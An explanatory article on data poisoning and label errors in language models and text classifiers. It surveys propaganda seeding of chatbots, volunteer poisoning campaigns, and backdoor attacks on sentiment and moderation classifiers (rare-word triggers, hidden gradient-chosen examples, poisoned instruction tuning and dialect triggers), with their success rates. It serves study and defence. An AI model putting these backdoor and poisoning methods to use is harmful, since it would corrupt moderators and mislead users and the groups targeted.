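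Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, audited ten chatbots and found that they repeated the Pravda network's false stories a third of the time. A month later, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for the Harvard Misinformation Review and found a far lower rate. NewsGuard has since published broader audits that do not single out Pravda, including *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

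| Audit | What it tested | Chatbots | False claim repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from Pravda sites | 10 | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions about claims on Pravda sites | 4 | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims about topics in the news | 10 | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims about topics in the news | 11 | Over 28% |

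Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between the first two audits. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard, wrote five about very specific claims that only Pravda sites made, and added three about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. They asked each question in a plain yes-or-no form 32 times across the four chatbots and two countries, for a total of 416 answers. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using some that were designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to call it false. The choice of chatbots also mattered. In the Harvard study, Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, far more often than the others.

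The researchers also found links to Pravda sites in 34 answers, or 8%, but only four of those answers used them to support a false claim. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34. None of the links appeared in response to the three widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than to a successful campaign to manipulate chatbots. They argue that a successful campaign would have produced links in answers to all kinds of questions.

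That argument is not decisive. Lawfare says that data voids and deliberate manipulation both occur, and the two can work together. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without targeting them. The effects of a successful campaign should also appear mainly in those voids, where planted text has little competition. The Harvard results do show that someone who asks an ordinary question about the war in Ukraine is unlikely to get a Pravda story in reply.

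These audits mainly measure retrieval. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained access to live search. Over the same period, the share of responses with false claims rose from 18% to 35%. Excluding refusals, 26% of the 2024 responses (18/69) contained false claims, so roughly half of the increase came from chatbots answering questions they would once have declined.

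The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and began quoting the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Alyukov and colleagues still got Pravda links from Copilot on 22 April. But the switch illustrates a weakness of blocking websites, because the same story can reappear at another address.

### Has Pravda reached the training data?

DFRLab searched Common Crawl and found that the number of archived pages from the main English-language Pravda site had grown from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. It also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, one of the few very large models available in pretrained form, had memorised propaganda. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the test could not show whether newer models have learned from them.

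Older propaganda gave mixed results. Common Crawl had saved an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine at least 17 times, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. The model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation's site, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A Chinese network's pages loaded their text only in a browser, so Common Crawl saved them empty, as it does with advertising slots.

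DFRLab says the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses". That is possible, but few of the pages may reach a training set. If they survived filtering at the same rate as the web documents collected for *Olmo 3*, about one in 80, some 500 would remain. Those pages would cover many different stories, whereas in *Believe It or Not* it usually took thousands of documents to make a model accept a single false claim. However, news articles may pass the filters more often than the average web page, and many Pravda stories push the same few themes. DFRLab thinks the risk is greater in languages other than English, and for smaller developers who filter public data less carefully.

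### Volunteers who plant false text

In June 2026, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, traces the story to r/poison, a group on the discussion site Reddit that began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. An incident record, OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), calls the group r/poisonai. Its members post absurd news, such as a claim that American regulators ruled that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, they want to get such posts into AI models to expose how readily the models present falsehoods as fact.

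The evidence suggests that DuckDuckGo's chatbot retrieved the story rather than learning it in training, although Gray writes that the model "absorbed" it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49, along with an unrelated report from ABC News. The invented date of death was 7 June, and the OECD had logged the incident by 25 June, which is too soon for a newly trained model. In one screenshot of the answer, the user had typed "when did trump die of rabies", a question that assumes the false claim.

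Poison Fountain, a second campaign that started in January 2026, targets model training. Futurism reports that it tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted text, and that its members reportedly work for major American AI companies. The number of participants is unclear.

No published test appears to show that either campaign has changed a trained model. The Reddit group's jokes are unlikely to do so. Models retain such obvious falsehoods least firmly, and each joke concerns a different subject, so few are repeated often enough to outweigh accurate text. Reddit also told Gray that it had recently caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments of all kinds. A campaign that repeated one believable claim about an obscure subject would have a better chance.

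In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one commenter defends this kind of protest by comparing it to copy protection, because companies that pay for data would get good data and companies that take it without paying would get poisoned data. Another replies that the project's statement doesn't mention payment and simply treats AI as a threat. A third argues that making AI worse, even temporarily, gains time for more effective action. Others expect the leading companies to carry on regardless.

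The argument from payment is the strongest, because the threat could matter in negotiations even if little of the poison works. But it requires poison that harms only those who take data without paying, and neither campaign can control who collects its text. The leading companies can afford to filter it out, while small developers and academic groups often cannot. Retrieval also affects the wrong people, since ordinary users are the first to read a false answer. A joke about rabies does them little harm, but the same method would work for false medical advice.

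Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that the volunteers are doing much the same thing as companies that write web pages to get their brands into chatbots' answers. 404 Media reports on research suggesting that such companies can sway AI search tools with short Reddit posts that closely match what users ask. Unlike the volunteers, these companies have good reason to make their claims believable.

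## How does poisoning mislead sentiment and hate-speech classifiers?

A classifier's mistakes are easier to miss than a chatbot's false statements, which a user reads and might doubt. A classifier outputs only a label, and people often count the labels or let software act on them without reading the texts. For example, a company may use a classifier to measure what thousands of reviewers think of its product, and a social network may use one to decide which posts to remove.

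### From labels to weights

The simplest classifiers for sentiment analysis, the automatic judgement of whether a text is positive or negative, give every word or phrase a weight. They add up the weights of those in a text and turn the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{positive}) = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times word $i$ occurs in the text and $w_i$ is its weight. Training sets the weights by comparing the probability with the label. If the label is "positive", one training step changes the weight of word $i$ by

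$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, x_i\,(1 - P)$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used this model to work out why some poisoned examples have more effect than others. Suppose a classifier gives "I love this phone" a 95% chance of being positive and "I hate this phone" a 5% chance. If both are labelled "positive" in training, the first raises the weight of "phone" by $0.05\eta$ and the second by $0.95\eta$, or 19 times as much. A negative review falsely labelled "positive" therefore raises a product's score more than a correctly labelled positive review does.

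Modern classifiers first use a neural network to turn the whole text into a list of numbers, then weight those numbers in much the same way.

### Flipping labels at random

Label flipping means giving training texts the wrong labels while leaving the texts alone. If someone flips a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random, correct labels outnumber false ones by

$$(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon = 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

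of the total. With 20% flipped, that is 60% of the labels, and with 45% flipped it is still 10%. The weight of a word such as "excellent" shrinks, but it stays positive.

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, trained BERT on 21,246 IMDB film reviews and flipped some of the labels at random. The table shows BERT's accuracy on correctly labelled test reviews. For the middle column, training stopped when accuracy peaked on a separate set of reviews, which also had flipped labels. For the last column, training continued until the model fitted its training set as well as it could.

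| Labels flipped | Accuracy, stopped at the peak | Accuracy, trained to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 92.1% | 86.3% |
| 40% | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| 45% | 80.1% | 59.0% |

Flipping 20% of the labels, more than 4,000 in total, lowered accuracy by less than 2 points when training stopped early enough. With longer training, the network memorised individual reviews together with their false labels.

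Simpler models can lose accuracy at lower poisoning rates. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which used images instead of text, flipping 5% of the labels lowered the accuracy of one such model by 2.4 points. But any ordinary test would reveal this damage, so it is of little use to an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

### Flipping labels on one kind of text

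False labels do much more harm when they are all on similar texts. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) used a program to sort IMDB reviews into 100 groups by how a trained network represented them. They picked one group, added mislabeled reviews like those in it to a training set of 12,500 unpoisoned reviews, and trained BERT on the result. They repeated this for a sample of the groups.

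| False reviews for each honest one in the group | Accuracy lost in the worst-hit group | Average loss in the five worst-hit groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 1 | 20.4 points | 12.9 points |
| 2 | 50.6 points | 30.3 points |

Accuracy on all other reviews fell by less than 1 point. The worst-hit group had roughly 130 honest reviews, so the heaviest attack needed about 260 false ones, or 2% of the training set. Zhu and colleagues' 20% rate involved about 16 times as many false labels, but they did little damage because they were scattered at random.

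None of the groups that Jagielski and colleagues attacked lost all its accuracy, even with two false labels for each true one. A model that judged each group only by that group's own examples would adopt the false labels as soon as they outnumbered the true ones. Real networks only partly work this way, presumably because they also draw on what they have learned from other texts.

The attacker's choice of group was limited, however. The program looked for reviews that the network already treated alike, and these might not share a product or subject the attacker cares about. In tests on other kinds of data, groups defined by characteristics such as race and education were usually harder to attack than those the program found.

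### Planting a phrase

An attacker can change a classifier's verdict on a particular product by planting training examples that target its name. In the film-review experiment described at the start, 50 examples that named *No Time to Die* turned a classifier's verdicts on the film from negative to positive, and examples that never named it sometimes did too. Wallace and colleagues also targeted the name of a research conference and the phrase "this talentless actor". With 50 examples that contained the target phrase, the attack worked every time for both, even though the second is an insult.

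Poisoned examples can work without naming the film because training responds to an example's effect on the parameters, not to the words as such. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss on a poisoned example, so that one training step changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g$. The effect on the attacker's loss is approximately

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\cdot g$$

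The last term contains the dot product of two gradients, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. Training on the example then lowers the attacker's loss and brings the model closer to the planned error. The formula does not require the example to contain the film's title.

Wallace and colleagues started with sentences that named the film and had a program replace the words step by step. The program used gradients to choose words that kept the effect. Because an attacker would not know the parameters of the victim's model, the researchers averaged the gradients over several models of their own and tested the results on newly trained ones.

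The hidden examples work only partly because the network represents them in much the same way as sentences about the film. Before the poisoning, many of the hidden examples were less similar to the film sentences in the network's representation than ordinary training examples were.

The researchers tried the same method on models that write text. They fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negative sentences after the words "Apple iPhone". Poisoned examples that named the iPhone had no effect until there were at least 50. With 150 poisoned examples that did not name it, nearly 20% of the model's sentences about the iPhone were negative. The text generator may have been harder to steer than a classifier because it has many possible continuations, whereas the classifier chooses between two labels.

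Researchers trained a German-English translation system on 160,239 sentence pairs and tried to make it translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". With more than 30 openly false pairs, the attack worked on all 36 test sentences. The hidden version needed more than 50 pairs to have an effect, and its success rate passed 40% when the researchers repeated pairs to bring the total to 150. They made this version easier by allowing the word "coffee" in the poisoned pairs, though not "iced" or "hot".

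### Downloading a poisoned model

Most organisations download a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on their own labelled texts, so an attacker who publishes a poisoned model can attack them without altering those texts. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, trained a backdoor into BERT using data in which half the texts contained a trigger, a meaningless letter pair such as "cf". They then fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would.

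The table shows how often adding triggers to a negative, toxic or spam text got it classified as positive, non-toxic or legitimate. The last two columns give scores on normal texts, measured by accuracy for sentiment and by F1 for the other tasks. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Task | Texts misclassified, clean model | Texts misclassified, poisoned model | Normal score, clean model | Normal score, poisoned model |
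|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 4.2% | 100% | 92.9 | 92.3 |
| Toxicity | 7.3% | 100% | 80.2 | 79.3 |
| Spam | 0.4% | 57.8% | 99.0 | 98.8 |

Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam classifiers were harder to mislead because spam e-mails contain many strong clues, such as repeated mentions of drugs or quick riches, which a few triggers cannot outweigh.

In these results, the attacker knew which data the user would fine-tune on. When the researchers prepared the attack with different data for the same kind of task, it still worked on at least 96.7% of toxic texts and on all negative reviews. For spam, preparing the attack this way reduced the poisoned model's normal score to 68.8, a drop that a user would notice.

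The backdoor survived partly because the clean texts hardly ever contained the triggers, so fine-tuning did little to change how the model handled them. The researchers also reduced conflict with later fine-tuning by training the backdoor to avoid cases where its gradient pointed against the gradient of the user's task. Fine-tuning in larger steps and smaller batches lowered the success rate of the attack on sentiment to 63.1%, but the attack on toxicity still worked every time.

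The researchers also made five company names, including Airbnb and Nvidia, act as triggers for positive sentiment. The classifier then labeled every negative test sentence to which they added the names as positive. As with the film's title, ordinary customers would set off such a trigger whenever they complained about the company.

### One poisoned set, many tasks

A single language model can also do many classification tasks if developers fine-tune it on written instructions, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", paired with answers. This is called instruction tuning, and its training data often combines datasets from many contributors. Wan and colleagues tested whether poisoning a few of those datasets would affect tasks whose own data was not poisoned.

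Researchers fine-tuned models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, five on sentiment and five on toxicity. They put a total of 100 poisoned examples into five of these datasets. Each was a negative text that mentioned "James Bond" but had a positive label. They then tested the models on 13 other datasets, four for sentiment and nine for problems such as hate speech, insults and attacks on people's identity. A model with 3 billion parameters gave the positive or harmless label to 92.8% of the negative texts that mentioned James Bond. Its accuracy on normal texts did not change.

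The attack also worked, though less well, when every poisoned example was correctly labelled, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. The model misclassified 55.6% of the texts with 100 such examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. The earlier formula explains why the attack was weaker. The model usually gives a correct label a higher probability than a false one, so training on it changes the weights less.

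The choice of examples affected how well the poisoning worked across tasks. In one comparison, 100 randomly chosen texts with false labels misled the model on 83.8% of test texts in the sentiment tasks but only 37.7% in the toxicity tasks. Examples the researchers selected for their likely effect misled it on about 70% in both.

Larger models were more vulnerable to this attack. The 3-billion-parameter model's error rate was more than double that of the 770-million-parameter model. But in a second experiment, meant to make models fail at any task that mentioned the trigger, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was affected least. Its average score fell by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest model.

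### Poisoned moderators

People tried to mislead moderation software before these experiments. In 2016, users of the message board 4chan started "Operation Google", replacing slurs with the names of technology companies and products, such as "Google" for Black people and "Skype" for Jews. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes the campaign as an attempt to poison Perspective, Google's tool for scoring how toxic a comment is. Like the padded spam described earlier, such posts poison the filter only if they become training examples. They would make it let through more coded abuse if they were labelled "harmless", and could make it flag ordinary posts about Google if they were labelled "hateful".

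*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) reported that users' feedback seemed to change the toxicity scores Perspective gave to phrases, which suggested that the system was learning from it. If so, users could have flipped labels simply by telling Perspective that an abusive phrase was harmless.

Developers can now use a general language model as a moderator by instructing it to answer "safe" or "unsafe". *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned language models, includes a backdoor that makes such a model classify harmful messages as safe. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes how attacks on a safety classifier can target product names or words for demographic groups. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) warns that instruction tuning is still vulnerable to poisoning, especially when developers use open-source data or examples from human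 annotators.

A trigger can be a writing style or dialect instead of a word. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) discusses an attack that rewrote instructions in the style of the Bible. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. They fine-tuned small language models on ordinary examples plus a few that paired a prompt in the dialect with a reply full of racist stereotypes. Poisoning 1% of the examples, or about 40, made one model's replies to prompts in the dialect markedly more toxic, while its replies to the same prompts in standard English changed comparatively little.

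These models wrote replies rather than classifying texts, but Abbas and colleagues point out that the same approach could work on moderation data. If toxic posts in a certain style are repeatedly labelled "safe", a classifier may learn to allow toxic posts in that style. Labelling harmless posts in that style "toxic" could make it remove harmless posts by people who write that way.

### Hateful posts passed, harmless posts removed

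Poisoning can harm a group by making a moderation classifier let through abuse of its members or block harmless discussion by and about them. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested both effects in *Fragile Giants*, using CivilComments, a collection of internet comments labelled for toxicity and the groups they mention. They flipped up to two-thirds of the labels in one subgroup at a time, such as harmless comments about Buddhists or toxic comments about Black people, and trained four versions of BERT on the altered data.

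The subgroup of harmless comments about Buddhists had only 314 examples, so the attack used about 210 false labels. One of the larger models lost 82 points of accuracy on such comments, while the smallest model lost 2. For toxic comments about Black people, a subgroup of 3,111 examples, the four models' losses differed by at most 22 points.

The smallest subgroups were hard to poison, with an average loss of 4 points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models did not generalise from so few false labels to the rest of the subgroup. Groups that rarely appear in the data therefore have some protection. That protection may be weaker in larger models, since all four models tested were tiny by current standards and the larger ones were usually easier to poison.

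An average can hide either harm because overall accuracy counts each group only in proportion to its size. Suppose a developer tests a moderation classifier on 10,000 posts, of which 100 concern a small religious group. The classifier is right 90% of the time until poisoning makes it misjudge every post about the group:

| Test posts | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, about the group | 40 | 36 | 0 |
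| Harmless, about the group | 60 | 54 | 0 |
| All others | 9,900 | 8,910 | 8,910 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,000 (90.0%) | 8,910 (89.1%) |

The classifier now passes every abusive post aimed at the group and removes every other post about the group, but its overall accuracy has fallen by less than 1 percentage point. It removes only 18 more posts in total, because it removes 54 more harmless posts and passes 36 more hateful ones.

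*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) states that ruining a classifier's results for one class or group can lower its overall accuracy by no more than that class or group's share of the test data. The study used a classifier that identifies vehicles by their sound, with trucks making up about 3% of the examples. After researchers changed 48 training labels (0.5% of the total) from "truck" to "car", the model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

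Measuring accuracy separately for each group would reveal damage like this, but only if someone has thought to include the group and labelled enough test posts about it. It would not reveal a backdoor with a trigger like "cf", because ordinary test posts do not contain the trigger.

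## How far do ordinary labelling errors distort text analysis?

Large collections of labelled texts contain many accidental labelling errors. As with planted errors, scattered ones usually do little harm to a classifier, but errors that are all in the same direction can badly distort both the classifier and any figures based on its output.

### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets. A program flagged examples where a trained classifier confidently predicted a different label, and five paid workers then judged each one. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. Among 25,000 IMDB film reviews, the program flagged 1,310 and the workers rejected the labels of 725, or 2.9% of all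 the reviews. For Amazon product reviews, the researchers checked a sample of the flagged labels and estimated that 3.9% of all labels were wrong.

The true error rates could be higher, because nobody checked the reviews that the program did not flag. When experts checked both flagged and unflagged examples in a collection of images, the estimated error rate rose from 6% to about 20%. But a majority of workers chose the opposite sentiment for only 173 of the 725 IMDB reviews, or 0.7% of the whole set. They reached no majority on the other 552, which may have been mixed reviews.

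Emotions are harder to label than sentiment. Google's GoEmotions dataset sorts 58,000 Reddit comments into 27 emotions and a neutral category. Surge AI had its own annotators check 1,000 of the comments and reported serious errors in 308. Surge AI sells labelling, so it had a commercial reason to find fault, but some of its examples are hard to dispute. Google's annotators had labelled "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love and "\*aggressively tells friend I love them\*" as anger. They were English speakers from India who saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, and Surge AI says both facts led them to miss sarcasm and American slang.

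*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a check of HateXplain, a collection of posts that crowdworkers labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Two specialists reviewed the 597 of 1,922 test posts on which a classifier had disagreed with the label. They found problems with 335, or 17% of the test set. Reading only disputed posts may have inclined them to doubt the labels, but it also meant they did not see any wrong labels that the classifier had reproduced.

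Another collection, Latent Hatred, has errors in both directions. *HateXScore* (2026) quotes a post reading "hate white people" that is labelled "non-hateful". *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found a tweet labelled "hate" that seems only to link to a news article about Israelis moving to Berlin.

Labelling errors can be much more common in some categories than in others. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset for sorting business documents, found that 10.5% of all labels were wrong. The rate was 4% for file folders but 31% for letters, which are often hard to tell from memos.

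### Mistakes and honest disagreement

Some of these apparent errors are differences of opinion. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate errors from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 pairs, and explained each label they chose. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error only if everyone who had chosen it now rejected their own explanation.

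The annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. About 15% of the different labels given to the sentence pairs were errors. After the researchers removed these, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 different labels each, which means much of the disagreement was not due to carelessness. Judging hate speech probably leaves even more room for opinion than judging whether one sentence follows from another.

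Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts in HateXplain, where three people labelled each post. In the test set, 43% of the disagreements were only about whether a post was hateful or offensive. The annotators had also marked the words behind their choice. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed on this point, more than half of the words marked by either person were marked by both. These pairs had apparently noticed the same insult but disagreed about whether it was hateful. With only three annotators per post, however, some of the disagreements could still be mistakes.

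What people consider hate speech depends partly on where they live. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared labels from annotators from several countries. On average, labels from any two countries agreed 78.8% of the time, less often than labels from randomly formed groups of the same annotators.

Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier on the annotators' majority label for each post. It matched the majority on 80% of the posts that annotators had agreed on but only 58% of the disputed ones. Training on how the annotators' votes split instead made no real difference. Another human annotator might not have matched the majority on the disputed posts much more often, so the low score does not prove that the classifier was wrong about them.

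GoEmotions probably contains plenty of honest disagreement too. According to *Agree not to Disagree*, a blog post on the dataset, all annotators chose exactly the same emotions for only 13.6% of comments. But *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) reports that at least two annotators agreed on at least one label for 94%. Either figure alone would be a misleading measure of the labels' reliability.

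### African American English marked as offensive

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed that labelling errors can fall mainly on one group of people. They trained a classifier on 24,783 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. Among tweets that the crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, the classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans. With a second dataset, the corresponding rates for tweets wrongly flagged as abusive were 26.0% and 4.5%.

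The researchers then asked new annotators whether tweets in the dialect could offend anyone. Annotators who saw only the text answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race. Some of the original labels therefore probably reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect. However, three-quarters of these new annotators were white, and some may have answered more cautiously to avoid seeming prejudiced.

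Later studies found the same bias elsewhere and looked for its causes:

- **Other datasets.** Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets. All of them called tweets in African American English abusive at substantially higher rates.
- **Swearing.** Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, removed profanity from texts in the dialect, which cut the share that classifiers flagged by roughly 20 to 30%. Bose, Pandey and Fund broadly confirmed this in a replication, but the size of the effect depended on which words they put in place of the profanity.
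- **Annotators' beliefs.** Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 Americans rate 15 posts. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find anti-Black posts less offensive and harmless posts in African American English more so.

The problem persists. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used toxicity model scored text in the dialect 1.8 times as toxic on average as text in standard English. But developers can reduce the bias by training a classifier to disregard signs of the dialect. When Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) did this in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, false alarms fell substantially and the classifier's performance otherwise hardly changed.

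The same bias affects emotion analysis. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, had Black speakers of the dialect label tweets written in it. Measured against those labels, a popular model called SpanEmo saw anger in 60% of the tweets that were not angry, compared with 25% for general American English. Suppose 10% of the tweets in each dialect were really angry and the model caught all of them. It would report anger in

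$$0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.90 = 32.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.10 + 0.60 \times 0.90 = 64\%$$

of the tweets, a large difference between two groups that were equally angry. In 2.7 million real tweets from Los Angeles, the researchers found that emotion models predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more Black residents. Only three Black annotators labelled the tweets in the dialect, so the exact error rates are uncertain.

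### Why random errors do less harm

Suppose that a certain kind of text deserves the label "positive" with probability $p$, and that annotators flip a share $r$ of all labels at random. The classifier then sees "positive" with probability

$$q = (1-r)\,p + r\,(1-p) = (1-2r)\,p + r$$

The first product covers the positive labels that stay as they are, and the second covers the negative ones that annotators flip. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

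$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2r)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

If a fraction $r$ of the labels in a two-class task is flipped at random, the difference between the two classes' probabilities is multiplied by $1-2r$. This is positive as long as $r$ is below one half, so the more likely class stays the same. With 20% of labels flipped, a probability of 90% becomes 74%, and 30% becomes 38%. The classifier needs roughly $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as many examples to learn the smaller differences, or 2.8 times as many at 20%.

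Now suppose that 20% of the posts in some dialect are offensive, and that annotators mark 40% of the harmless ones as offensive but make no other mistakes. The share of posts with the label "offensive" becomes

$$0.20 + 0.40 \times 0.80 = 0.52$$

A classifier that recognises only the dialect would now call every such post offensive. Randomly flipping 40% of all the labels would make more of them wrong (40% instead of 32%), but the share marked "offensive" would be 44%, still below half. Collecting more data overcomes random errors but not one-sided ones, because the new labels have the same bias.

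Northcutt and colleagues found that the errors in their datasets were mostly systematic. They compared 34 image classifiers on the mislabelled pictures. The classifier that agreed best with the original labels fell to 29th place after people corrected them, apparently because it had learned the annotators' habits.

Random errors can distort the result when someone counts the labels directly. If 5% of posts are hateful and annotators flip 10% of the labels, they will report $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.1 = 14\%$ as hateful. Most posts are harmless, so many more labels flip to "hateful" than away from it.

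### Wrong labels in the test set

Developers measure accuracy by comparing a classifier's answers with the labels of a test set. If those labels are wrong too, a correct answer can count as a mistake. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate and 10% of two-way test labels are flipped independently of its mistakes. It matches the test label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

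If 10% of the labels in a two-category test set are wrong at random, a classifier with a true accuracy of 95% would score 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% would score 82%. The better classifier still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 5 points to 4. Even a perfect classifier would score only 90%.

Errors that the classifier shares with the test labels have the opposite effect and can make a biased classifier look good. In Sap and colleagues' first dataset, the classifier raised many false alarms on African American English, yet it was 94.3% accurate on that dialect and only 87.5% accurate on white-aligned English. Its accuracy and false alarm rate on African American English are compatible only if at least 87% of those test tweets were labelled "offensive". If annotators applied that label too freely, the classifier was marked correct when it repeated their mistakes.

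### From wrong labels to a published figure

Suppose a research group uses a classifier to measure hate speech in 10,000 posts, of which 500 (5%) are hateful. The classifier catches 90% of the hateful posts and correctly labels 95% of the others as not hateful. The group later retrains it on data in which annotators have missed many coded insults, and the share of hateful posts it catches falls to 60%.

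| | Original classifier | After bad training data |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 450 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 475 of 9,500 | 475 of 9,500 |
| All posts flagged | 925 | 775 |
| Share of posts flagged | 9.25% | 7.75% |
| Flagged posts that are hateful | 49% | 39% |

Readers of the published figures would conclude that hate speech had fallen by 16%, although the posts were the same. The second figure is also closer to the true 5%, even though the classifier is worse.

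Researchers can correct the total if they know the classifier's error rates. Let $\pi$ be the true share of hateful posts, $t$ the share of them that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags. The share it flags in total is $q = t\pi + f(1-\pi)$. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the original classifier, it recovers the truth:

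$$\frac{0.0925 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 5\%$$

If the group keeps using the old error rates after retraining, the result is

$$\frac{0.0775 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} \approx 3.2\%$$

With the new catch rate of 0.60, the corrected estimate would be 5% again. The correction therefore requires a new check whenever the classifier or the kind of text changes. Checks for rare categories need large samples. A random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about 50 hateful ones, enough to measure a 90% catch rate only to within about 8 percentage points either way.

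Real classifiers can have much larger error rates. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, used three general language models to label 500 tweets, 43.0% of which were hateful according to human annotators. Mistral flagged 94.9% of the hateful tweets but also 60.4% of the others, giving an estimated share of 75.2%. The formula corrects this to 43%, as it must when the error rates come from the same tweets. But if Mistral flagged 55% of the harmless tweets in a new collection with the same share of hate speech, a researcher who used the old rates would get 34%. Small changes in the error rates have large effects because the denominator, $t-f$, is only 0.345.

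A second model, Zephyr, correctly estimated the share at 43.0%. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones as hateful, but these errors happened to cancel out. A researcher who checked only the total would have trusted the model. Kotte did not trace any of these errors to particular training examples.

Even careful labels can produce conflicting figures if datasets define a category differently. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, trained a network to label emotions as three datasets do, then applied it to the same 2,765 texts. It found fear in 71% of them when following one dataset and in 8% when following GoEmotions. The two versions ranked the texts in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, so they differed mainly in their threshold for labelling a text as fear, and a simple adjustment can correct much of that difference.

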